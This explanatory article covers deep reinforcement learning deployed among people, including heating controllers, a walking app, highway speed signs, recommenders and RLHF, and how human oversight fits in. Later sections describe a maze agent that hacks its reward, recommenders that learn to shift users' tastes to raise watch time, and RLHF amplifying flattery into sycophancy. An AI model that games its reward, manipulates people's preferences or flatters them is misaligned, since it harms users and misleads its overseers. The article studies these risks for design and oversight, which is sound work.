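# Keeping humans in the loop when deep reinforcement learning is deployed among people

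## What are deep reinforcement learning, a socio-technical system and a human in the loop?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. It first drew wide attention through games such as Go and Atari video games. By the start of the 2020s it had moved into practical use. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists cooling Google's data centres, choosing notifications on Facebook and carrying out parts of electronic trading at J.P. Morgan.

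When deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) software plays Go, a bad move hurts nobody, but when it is used in heating systems, in factories or on roads, people respond to what it does and are affected by its mistakes. The usual proposal for making such uses safe is to keep a human in the loop. That phrase is older than deep RL and covers several different jobs, so it helps to know first how the software works and where a person could be involved.

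### The cycle of observation, action and reward

Heating makes a good first example because nothing about it is exotic. Brandi, Coraci and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Management of a Residential Heating System Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a computer model of a five-storey apartment building in Turin. Every 30 minutes of simulated time the controller receives 26 numbers, among them the hour, the outdoor temperature, the time until the occupants come home and how far each floor is from its target temperature. These are its observations. It then sets the heating power for each of the five floors, anywhere from zero to that floor's maximum, and this is its action. The simulation moves on by half an hour and a formula scores the result:

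reward = −δ × (heating energy used) − β × (target temperature − actual temperature)²

The temperature term counts only when someone is home. Brandi and colleagues chose a version with δ = 0.1 and β = 1, so missing the target by one degree is penalized as much as using 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and missing it by two degrees as much as using 40. This formula is the reward function, and the controller learns when to switch on the heating using only the score it produces.

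The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually written π. It can specify a single action for each situation or give a probability to each possible action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real sensors rarely capture everything relevant about the present state. The Turin controller also receives temperature readings from up to two hours earlier, presumably because a heated floor stores warmth that a single air reading does not reveal.

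Training aims to raise the whole stream of rewards, not just the next one. The quantity it maximises is the expected discounted return:

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t+1</sub> + γ r<sub>t+2</sub> + γ² r<sub>t+3</sub> + … = Σ γ<sup>k</sup> r<sub>t+k+1</sub>

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to just below 1. The discount factor sets the time horizon, which is how far ahead consequences still matter. Brandi and colleagues tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and settled on 0.9. With half-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one day away counts about 0.6% as much as an immediate one, so the controller in effect plans a few hours ahead. At 0.99, the same reward would count about 62% as much.

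A value function is an estimate of the return to come. V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the return to expect from state s when policy π is in charge, and Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in that state and following π afterwards. Q is the handier of the two, because anyone who knew the best achievable Q for every action could simply pick the action with the highest number. The classic method for finding it, Q-learning, corrects a table of guesses after every step:

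Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket compares the old guess with a slightly better informed one, which is the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted best guess for the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old guess moves toward the new one. François-Lavet and colleagues note that the table settles on the right values if the software keeps trying every action in every state. The software therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A common method is to take a random action some small fraction of the time and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. The Turin algorithm instead adds a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random.

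If each of the 26 observations is divided into just ten levels, the table needs 10<sup>26</sup> rows. A neural network replaces the table with a function that has adjustable parameters, and it produces an answer even for situations that never came up in training. It can also work from raw input. One early system learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. However, adjusting the network for one situation changes its output for others. François-Lavet and colleagues describe how errors can spread this way, making learning slow or unstable and making some actions look better than they are.

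### Simulators, live systems and old records

An agent that learns by trial and error needs somewhere to make mistakes. The Turin heating controller trained in a simulator, so no tenants went cold while it learned. It repeated the same two winter months 25 times, equivalent to a little over four years of heating. However, somebody must build the simulator, and the policy learns to control the simulated building, which may differ from the real one.

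Training on the live system avoids this problem because the experience is real, but mistakes then have real consequences. The remaining option is to train on logged data, the records from an earlier controller or a human operator. Learning from a fixed batch of records is called offline learning, and learning while acting is called online learning. Offline training disturbs nobody, but the agent cannot try an action to see what would happen.

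Many projects combine these ways of training. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a reinforcement-learning controller for a month of winter in an occupied house in Indiana. They used no simulator. They first fitted the controller to a month of records to imitate the existing thermostat control, then let it update itself every midnight on the day's data. It was a small physics-based model with nine adjustable numbers, not a deep network, but the order of training is the same. It used 22% less energy than the existing controller. The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times. The first was on day two, when the software was still calibrating itself and set the temperature too low.

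Results from one house support only limited conclusions. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier field trials of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days of testing. Three of the trials used controllers trained in a simulator first, and the fourth used one that learned entirely on the live system.

Whether the system keeps learning after launch is a separate choice. Brandi and colleagues froze their policy and tested it on two further simulated months under four sets of conditions. In all four, it used roughly 2% to 6% less heating energy than a conventional controller. Temperature control improved less consistently. The running total of degrees outside the comfort range fell from 1,448 to 592 with the building unchanged, but only from 509 to 506 when they doubled the building's internal mass. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a factory arm that has learned to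 pick up one type of object. With its policy frozen, it would most likely fail to adapt to another type.

A policy that keeps learning can adapt, but it is harder to check because the version that passed last week's test is no longer the one in use. Learning from bad data can also make the policy worse. In the Indiana house, communication faults sometimes kept a command from reaching the thermostat, so the log paired the command with a temperature change it had not caused.

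### A heating system with people in it

A socio-technical system is a set of machines, people, rules and institutions whose results depend on how they interact. The Turin building is a small example. The controller warms a flat, a tenant finds it stuffy and opens a window, the temperature drops, and the controller adds more heat. The energy bill therefore depends on how the controller and the tenant respond to each other.

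Brandi and colleagues partly modelled the tenants, which is more than many simulations do. A statistical model used conditions such as temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide to estimate the probability that someone would open or close a window. But the window's position was not one of the controller's 26 observations, so the controller could detect an open window only from the falling temperature. The simulated tenants also had fixed habits, so they could not lose patience with the system or learn to get round it.

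*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) studied smart thermostats in field experiments, using almost four million logged events. The thermostats were ordinary commercial-style devices and the study was not about deep RL, but its lesson applies there too. Engineering models had assumed that users would comply perfectly, and users' behavior reduced the savings and explained the gap between forecast and result. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that people frequently overrode the programmed schedule. Some estimates show electricity use rising by 2.3% and gas use by 4.2%.

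Designers decide whether the software takes any account of people. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, point out that defining the states and observations determines whether people and their behaviour are part of the system at all. These definitions are part of the specification, which is the designers' choice of observations, actions, reward and time horizon. A specification can miss a lot, as the Indiana trial shows. When the occupants sent in their second and third complaints, the house was at 18°C, exactly the temperature they had asked for, so nothing was wrong by the reward function's measure of comfort.

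### Where a person can stand

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show software and an environment exchanging actions and rewards, but leave out people. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that this is misleading because people currently supply the reward function. He divides a reinforcement learning project into five steps.

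People first identify a problem that suits deep reinforcement learning and is worth the cost, which takes technical and business judgement. They then formulate it by choosing the states, actions and reward, ideally with help from someone who knows the domain. For the learning step, they choose the data, simulator, algorithm and computing budget. Someone then decides whether to deploy the resulting policy, and may instead conclude that the formulation was wrong, since a policy can earn high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. After deployment, people supervise the system, retrain it when its surroundings change and revise the reward when the organisation's needs change.

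Taylor pairs the learning step with an optional one, human-accelerated learning, in which people help the software learn faster. It is the only step for which he lists all five of his groups: business staff, subject experts, operations engineers, RL specialists and laypeople. They can help in different ways. For example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can say which of two attempts looked better.

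Taylor's argument is a useful response to claims that these systems learn autonomously, but it proves less about safety than it might seem to. If writing the reward function counts as being in the loop, then every deep RL system has a human in the loop, including systems that nobody can stop. Safety depends on what a particular person can change and how long they have to change it.

| Place | What the person can change | How quickly they must act |
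|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Observations, permitted actions, reward, horizon, and hard limits such as an automatic shut-off | Before training starts; no clock is running |
| Demonstrating or correcting during training | Which behaviour the policy picks up | Demonstrations at their own pace; live corrections while the action is under way |
| Approving each output | Whether one particular action goes ahead | Before the action; the system waits |
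| Supervising live operation | Whether to override or stop the system | Before harm occurs: perhaps a second in a car, hours in a cooling flat |
| Reviewing afterwards | The next version, and any remedy for those affected | Days or longer; too late for the action itself |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, puts most emphasis on human oversight while a system is running. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. People can also exercise oversight at the design stage or in later audits, but only an operator watching in real time can stop a decision before it takes effect.

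That reasoning fits the cases the EDPS has in mind, such as a welfare claim that an official has time to consider, but it fits a heating controller less well. The Turin system chooses 240 power settings a day for one small building. Whittlestone and colleagues use building energy as their example of a system that makes too many small decisions for anyone to review, even after the fact. They suggest designing limits into the system so that it shuts off and alerts someone when a reading passes a threshold, but they leave open whether that is enough oversight.

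### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose input or approval the system needs in order to learn or act. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. When people are out of the loop, the system runs and nobody can intervene.

The distinction between in, on and out of the loop is best known from the debate over weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The Pentagon's 2012 weapons directive had its own term for supervised weapons, but it classed both supervised and unsupervised weapons as "autonomous weapon systems", as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.

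*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop was the engineer's feedback loop, in which a controller measures the effect of its last action before choosing the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply feedback or labels for further training. One engineer who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean someone who can stop the system, while another means someone who rates its outputs but has no power to stop it.

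DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the phrase "human in the loop" from military policy, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers the whole task of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance.

Whether the occupants of the Indiana house were in the loop also depends on what the loop includes. If it is only the midnight update, they were outside it, because the reward came from temperature and energy use and not from their survey answers. But they were inside it if the loop is the whole month-long trial, in which researchers used the survey to monitor comfort.

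## Why is deep RL harder to apply safely when people are part of the system?

Deep RL has done best where the software could practise almost without limit and where conditions changed little between training and use. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, identify both as common features of its successes. One of their examples is the racing game Gran Turismo, where a policy trained entirely in simulation beat champion human players without further learning. Crashes during training caused no harm, and the cars handled the same way in the races as they had in training.

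Deep RL tends to be harder to apply safely when people are part of the system. Learning by trial and error can hurt people or drive them away, and people change, sometimes because of what the system does. It is also harder to say what the system should achieve when people are involved.

### What the reward leaves out

Training does not optimize a policy for anything that its reward function leaves out. This matters little in a game, where the score is the goal, but driving has no equivalent score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a driving reward might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Since a reward is a single number, someone must also decide how to weigh these against each other, for example how much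 of a passenger's time must be saved to justify frightening a cyclist. Passengers and cyclists may disagree about that trade-off, and so may people in different cities.

Many designers instead reward things that good drivers usually do. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found 13 that did this, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Shaping is tempting because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, and software learns slowly when rewards come that late. Standard textbooks nevertheless advise rewarding the outcome and leaving the method to the software.

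Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. As far as they could tell, designers trained a policy, watched what it did and adjusted the reward. Some better tools now exist. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, though the score can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a more orderly method that starts from a written description of the task, picks out measurable results and sets their weights by asking someone to compare outcomes. The paper still describes trial and error as common, even among experts.

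### People are partly hidden, and they change

A Markov decision process assumes that the software can observe the current state, which is rarely true when people are part of the system. Researchers often use a variant called the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the software receives only incomplete or noisy signs of the state.

The main case in Gazi and colleagues' survey is HeartSteps, a phone app that decides at several points each day whether to suggest a walk. It learns with much simpler methods than deep RL, but like deep RL, it can't observe everything that affects how a person responds. The app can use the time, the weather, the user's location and how much she has walked lately, but it can't directly measure whether she slept badly or is fed up with the app.

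Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) observe in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that work on autonomous machines often treats the human as an unmodelled disturbance, much as an autopilot might treat a gust of wind. Control engineers then design the machine to stay safe across a range of disturbances. This is a sensible way to keep a robot arm from hitting a passer-by, but people, unlike wind, can get used to a machine and learn how to get round it.

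The software's actions can change how people respond to it later. A HeartSteps user who gets too many suggestions may stop noticing them, find them a burden or give up on the app. The software's estimate of how well a suggestion works is then out of date.

Other changes come from outside. Researchers have deployed HeartSteps four times, once with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, twice with adults in the Northwest who had moderately raised blood pressure, and once with adults in the Southwest who had obesity. They have also dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the reward.

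Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this the software could handle alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that agents should keep learning from their reward after launch, because relying on people to decide when and how to update the policy will "leave performance on the table indefinitely". Gazi and colleagues see a need for human oversight and new analysis between deployments. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Continued learning can adapt to changes in how people respond, as when walkers tire of a message, but it cannot reveal that the reward measures the wrong thing, because the agent's behavior is judged only by that reward.

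### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways a system's actions come back to affect it. One is control feedback, the policy's moment-to-moment reaction to what it observes. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature, turns on the furnace and measures again. Its rule stays the same, and engineers have long experience designing such rules by hand.

With behavioural feedback, the software adjusts its policy by comparing what it did with the reward that followed. A smart thermostat, for example, might learn to heat more aggressively in winter. The new policy produces new data, which shape the next policy. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in a blog post on the same scheme, *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, that the current policy, the stored data and the surroundings become so intertwined that it is hard to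 trace a failure to its cause. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Gilbert and colleagues give the case of someone who starts watching violent extremist videos on YouTube. If the system learns to offer more of them until that person sees nothing else, it is unclear who is responsible.

Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, passes through parts of the world that the system's specification leaves out. If a smart thermostat keeps a house warmer, the occupants may dress differently and other appliances may use more electricity. If a news site recommends whatever gets clicks, editors may start writing clickbait headlines, although the designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed. The reward function has no term for the harm these effects do, so training doesn't discourage them.

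Freezing a policy stops only behavioural feedback. The policy still reacts to its observations, and the editors still adapt to it. Gilbert and colleagues expect companies to start with offline training because it carries less risk. They want continuous monitoring even for policies trained this way, because a frozen policy cannot adapt as its surroundings change.

### A video that changes its viewer

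Gilbert and colleagues illustrate these ideas with an imaginary video app that earns reward for watch time. Some invented numbers show how such an app could change its users.

Suppose the app can show one of two kinds of video. A balanced video gets 10 minutes of viewing a day. A provocative one gets only 8 minutes on the first day, but it changes the user's taste and so gets 14 on the second. An objective that covers only the first day favors the balanced video, 10 minutes to 8, but one that covers both days favors the provocative video, 22 to 20.

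With a discount factor γ, the second day counts for γ times as much as the first. The balanced video is then worth 10 + 10γ and the provocative one 8 + 14γ, so the provocative video is worth more when 4γ > 2, or γ > 0.5.

| Discount factor γ | Balanced video | Provocative video | The policy picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 10 | 8 | Balanced |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | Either |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20.6 | Provocative |
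| 1 (both days count equally) | 20 | 22 | Provocative |

If the new taste lasts, and the provocative video keeps getting 14 minutes of viewing every day after the first, the threshold drops to γ = 1/3.

When the reward is minutes watched, the software can learn to change users' tastes because doing so increases viewing time, even though nobody intended it to. It can learn this from data in which people who saw a provocative video one day watched for longer the next, without having any concept of taste.

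The reward function is also the same in every row of the table, and only γ differs. Lambert and colleagues note that researchers in the lab commonly adjust the horizon until they get the behaviour they want. An engineer could switch this app from one video to the other by changing γ, while thinking of it as a technical setting.

Watch time is a proxy for what users get out of the app, but it doesn't measure whether a change in their tastes has left them worse off. Someone who slowly came to love opera might produce exactly the same viewing figures as someone who slowly came to love conspiracy theories. Experiments are needed to find out whether real recommendation systems learn to change people in this way.

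### Practising on people

The app has to show somebody the provocative video to find out what happens on day two. When the system acts on people, exploration is an experiment on them. Gilbert and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning on users involves such experiments, yet technology companies do not have to meet the established ethical standards for experiments on human subjects.

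The HeartSteps trials took a more careful approach. In the first deployment, the app used no learning algorithm and decided at random, with fixed 60–40 odds, whether to send a suggestion. In the second, an algorithm learned as it went, but the researchers never let the probability of sending a suggestion reach 0 or 1. The app therefore sometimes chose the option it had estimated to be worse. This probably reduced the benefit to participants slightly and gave the researchers better data for designing the next version. That trade-off seems reasonable when the worst outcome is an unhelpful message about walking, but it would be harder to defend for a drug dose.

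There is also far less data to learn from when people are involved. The Turin heating controller went through the same two winter months 25 times, but a person's months can't be repeated. With only a few noisy observations from each participant, the HeartSteps team could not reliably learn the long-run effects of a suggestion while the app was running. They had the second version look only at the number of steps in the next half hour, and added an estimate of later effects from the first trial. Participants in that trial did not have raised blood pressure, unlike those who got the second version, so the estimate may have been wrong for the second group. Gazi and colleagues present this as a deliberate tradeoff, since the simpler method was probably biased but less likely to make erratic choices early on.

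Where mistakes could injure someone, researchers try to keep exploration away from people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends prioritizing near misses, controlled disturbances and safe substitute tasks around people and on public roads. Designers can also penalize harmful actions in the reward. But Lambert and colleagues note that the software must then estimate which actions are harmful, and it is hard to predict where the crucial one will occur.

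A good simulator of people would solve much of this, but it would have to include how they respond to the system. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to set the speed limits on electronic signs above Interstate 24, near Nashville. They trained it in a traffic simulator, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, and also tested it at other rates of obedience. But the simulated drivers, like the simulated tenants in Turin, had fixed habits, so they could not learn to distrust a sign that had been wrong before.

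The team then measured how closely the simulator matched real traffic. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, and measured the difference between every pair of samples. The simulated runs were very similar to one another, while the real rush hours varied more. The differences between simulated and real samples were larger than those within either group. Zhang and colleagues still call the policy robust because it seldom broke the highway authority's rules on the road. That is somewhat reassuring, but a policy can follow the rules and still affect drivers in ways the simulator did not predict.

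### Four design choices and their risks

Designers create many of these problems before training starts, when they write the specification. Gilbert and colleagues describe four choices designers have to make and pair each with a characteristic risk.

Scoping the horizon means deciding how far ahead the software plans and how much of an activity it takes in. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before a stop sign, causing other drivers to drive defensively around it. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead. The associated risk is "inappropriate flow", where information passes between people or settings in ways that violate their norms. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to keep both viewers and video makers on the platform needs to collect and combine information about both groups.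 In the video example, lengthening the horizon from one day to two was enough that the policy could get more reward by changing the user's taste.

Designers who define a reward risk reward hacking, in which the software earns a high reward in a way they did not intend. Lambert and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to cross a maze quickly but may avoid the maze altogether if the reward only penalises time. Designers can look for such problems by removing one part of the reward at a time, retraining and seeing what changes. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that several versions of the reward may pass this test and still reflect different ideas of the job. For example, the designer of a dishwashing robot could give it a measure of a clean dish and let it work out its own method, which might mean reorganising the kitchen around the robot. Or she could teach it to wash up the way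 people already do.

Pruning information means deciding what the software can observe and do. Leaving things out makes training much easier. At a junction with stop signs on all sides, a self-driving car might consider only its distance from other vehicles and ignore hand gestures, horns and where pedestrians are looking. Pedestrians then have to make up for what the car misses. If one company's cars came to dominate a city, the authorities might redesign its streets and rules around what those cars can sense. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk regulatory capture, economists' term for regulators coming to serve the industry they are supposed to control. They quote Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who suggested that the industry work with government to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building cars that can cope with every odd thing a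 pedestrian might do.

Training multiple agents, the last of the four choices, brings the risk of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start using it as a target. Each agent's actions are part of the others' environment, so when all of them learn, that environment keeps changing. In Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nathan Lambert, one of the four authors, lists further difficulties, including that the agents may have different goals and that the problem grows exponentially if each one has to take account of all those nearby. Gilbert and colleagues' paper gives the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the market. Those algorithms were not deep RL systems, but they show that such interactions can quickly become too fast for people to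 supervise.

The Nashville signs avoid the worst of this problem because their 67 controllers share one policy and choose in order along the road, each using its neighbour's latest decision as an input. The problem is much harder when different organisations build the agents. In November 2022, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), researchers sent 100 partly automated cars onto the same road, Interstate 24, for five mornings, with more than 150 specially trained drivers, to test ways of smoothing stop-and-go traffic. Some of the cars' controllers came from reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes. The signs did not start using their learned policy until March 2024, so the two systems never interacted.

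The design choices match the risks only loosely. Clickbait is a case of Goodhart's law that can occur with only one recommender, and the video app's problem comes from its reward as much as from its horizon. So the list is more useful as a set of questions to ask before training. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to record their answers in documents they call Reward Reports.

### Energy, road traffic and social media

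How much all this matters depends on where the system is used. The Interconnects essay proposes three axes for deciding which uses need extra oversight: how well designers can model the thing they are acting on, how far the effects stay inside the system as they have defined it, and how much regulation already exists to build on. Applied to the three fields that Gilbert and colleagues study, they give roughly this picture:

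| Field | Can the dynamics be modelled? | How closed is the system? | What regulation exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mostly; physics governs the flow of electricity | Nearly closed in a data centre; much less so in a national grid | Rules for utilities, plus engineering limits |
| Road traffic | Well for routes and overall flow; poorly for how people negotiate a junction | Partly; effects spread to other streets and other road users | Extensive traffic law |
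| Social media | Poorly; norms are informal and change fast | Open; effects reach users' health, the news and politics | Little in 2022, more since |

Energy is the easiest of the three. Engineers know which actions would cut the power, so they can remove them from the list the software chooses from. The difficulty grows with the number of people and companies involved. In 2016 a storm and a drop in wind power left South Australia short of electricity. The system automatically drew more from neighbouring Victoria, which overloaded the link between them, cut South Australia off and blacked out its whole grid. Gilbert and colleagues put much of the blame on market participants not behaving as the system's designers had assumed. No reinforcement learning was involved, so the blackout is not evidence about deep RL, but a learned policy for running a grid would have to rely on similar assumptions.

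Opinions differ more about traffic. Lambert's essay rates transport as safe on the first axis, since finding a route is a well-understood mathematical problem. In a later paper, Gilbert and colleagues, including Lambert, are more doubtful, because the rules of the road are incomplete and people constantly adapt them on the spot. Both views can be right, because traffic on a motorway is much simpler than at a city junction.

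Nashville's speed limit signs are the best evidence that deep RL can work among people when the task is narrow enough. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system made about 34 million decisions affecting 28 million trips in its first six months. Each controller uses five numbers: traffic speed and density at two points, and the limit chosen by the neighbouring controller. It can pick only 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour.

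Fixed rules then narrow the choice further. As drivers approach a jam, the limit may not drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Posted limits must also stay close to the actual speed of traffic, partly so that officials can explain them to motorists. This requirement rules out some cleverer schemes for breaking up traffic waves. Staff at the traffic centre can also set lower maximums, for example around roadworks.

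Signs with the standard 70-mile-per-hour maximum showed the policy's choice unaltered about 98% of the time. In the eastbound rush hour that fell to 86.5%, so the fixed rules changed its choice more often when the road was busiest. Compared with the hand-written program that ran the signs before, the learned policy gave correct warnings of slow traffic 14% more often and reacted to unexpected jams with 75% less delay. Crashes on the road were 26% lower with variable speed limits than without them, but that figure is preliminary, and the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from deep RL.

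Social media does worst on all three axes. Gilbert and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of a good feed, and that things such as styles of public criticism change too fast for designers to write down. The effects also extend well beyond the user. Regulation was thin when they wrote in early 2022. Later that year the European Union adopted its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommendation systems create. Such a law can make companies look for harm, but people's reactions remain just as hard to model.

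### What deep RL adds

Feedback between people and machines can occur without deep RL. A fixed rule that always recommends a user's most-watched topic can bore her or keep her from finding anything new. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label, such as whether someone will click, and using the model also changes what it predicts. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's face in a video's preview image. At first, the face may predict clicks well. Once the recommender relies on it, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their own preview images, and the face no longer predicts clicks well.

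Language models may be part of a larger loop of this kind. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how they learn from human behaviour while increasingly shaping it, so that later models learn from people earlier ones have influenced. It calls the long-run effects "genuinely unknown". Gilbert and colleagues blamed social media platforms for various harms in 2022, but those platforms mostly used supervised learning at the time, so the harms are not evidence against deep RL in particular.

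In the video app example, deep RL adds an incentive to change the user's taste. A supervised model that predicts today's viewing would choose the balanced video, because it predicts 10 minutes for that video and 8 for the provocative one. If the user's taste changed for some other reason, the model would start predicting 14 minutes for the provocative video and show her more of it, which could deepen the change. But it would not give up two minutes of viewing today to start that change.

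A contextual bandit, a simpler relative of deep RL, experiments with different actions but counts only the immediate reward, so it won't give up the two minutes of viewing today either. Gilbert and colleagues say that such methods cannot plan to manipulate people over longer periods. A deep RL system with a discount factor γ above 0.5 will give up the two minutes, because its objective includes the effect of today's choice on tomorrow's viewing.

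A deep RL recommender can run experiments to learn which choices bring more reward later, and update its policy from the results. The neural network lets it use long, detailed viewing histories and treat each user differently. It also makes the policy harder to check, because firm mathematical guarantees about a deep network's behavior are difficult to get.

Companies can also end up changing their users without deep RL. If engineers test two versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with more viewing, they may keep a version that got more viewing by changing its users, whether or not they notice why it did better. Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of process "human-driven RL". It is slower, and someone sees the results before each change and can ask why viewing went up. With a system that updates itself, people get that chance only if its designers build it in.

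## What happens when people's reactions are the reward?

The heating controllers got their reward from thermometers and energy meters. A recommender or chatbot often gets its reward from the people it serves, as clicks, minutes watched or a thumbs-up. These people are in the loop, but they are also part of what the system acts on. It can increase its reward by serving them better, or by flattering them, hiding mistakes from them or changing what they like.

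### From ratings to a reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question a user might ask, so developers of language models learn one from people's judgements, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a widely copied version. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. Finally, the team trained the language model on new prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is its observation and the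 answer is its action.

To turn rankings into scores, the reward model treats each one as a set of contests between two answers, A and B:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

Here r is the score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The score reflects only which answer people picked, not their reasons. If raters like both accuracy and compliments, either will raise it.

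The language model then learns to maximise

average score − β × (drift from the original model)

The drift term discourages strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, and β sets how strongly. Some invented numbers show what this does to a mild bias. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one are equally accurate, and raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time. That is odds of 1.5 to 1, so the flattering answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. For this objective the best policy has an exact solution, in which training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>. If the original model flattered in 10% of its answers, the trained one behaves like this:

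| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86% |

At the lowest setting, the model flatters in 86% of its answers, even though the plain answer won 40% of the comparisons. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they want to hear. The arithmetic shows how training can amplify sycophancy, but some of it may also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates them.

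### Simulated viewers

Flattery exploits a taste the rater already has, but a system can also raise its score by changing the rater's tastes, as the imaginary video app did. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained recommender would change the tastes of simulated people.

Each simulated viewer had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and all tastes started near 130 degrees. At every step the recommender offered several items and the viewer picked one. Engagement was higher the better the item matched her current taste. She then adjusted her taste, balancing what she already liked against what the feed seemed more likely to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They also made viewers choose less randomly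 in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving viewers there.

They trained one policy that counted only the next choice and another, using RL, with a long horizon. They then scored the items that viewers picked in three ways:

| Engagement measured by | Short-sighted policy | Long-horizon RL | Long-horizon RL with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
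| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon RL got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted policy, but what viewers ended up choosing had no value by the tastes they started with. The short-sighted policy shifted tastes in the same direction, but less, so shortening the horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

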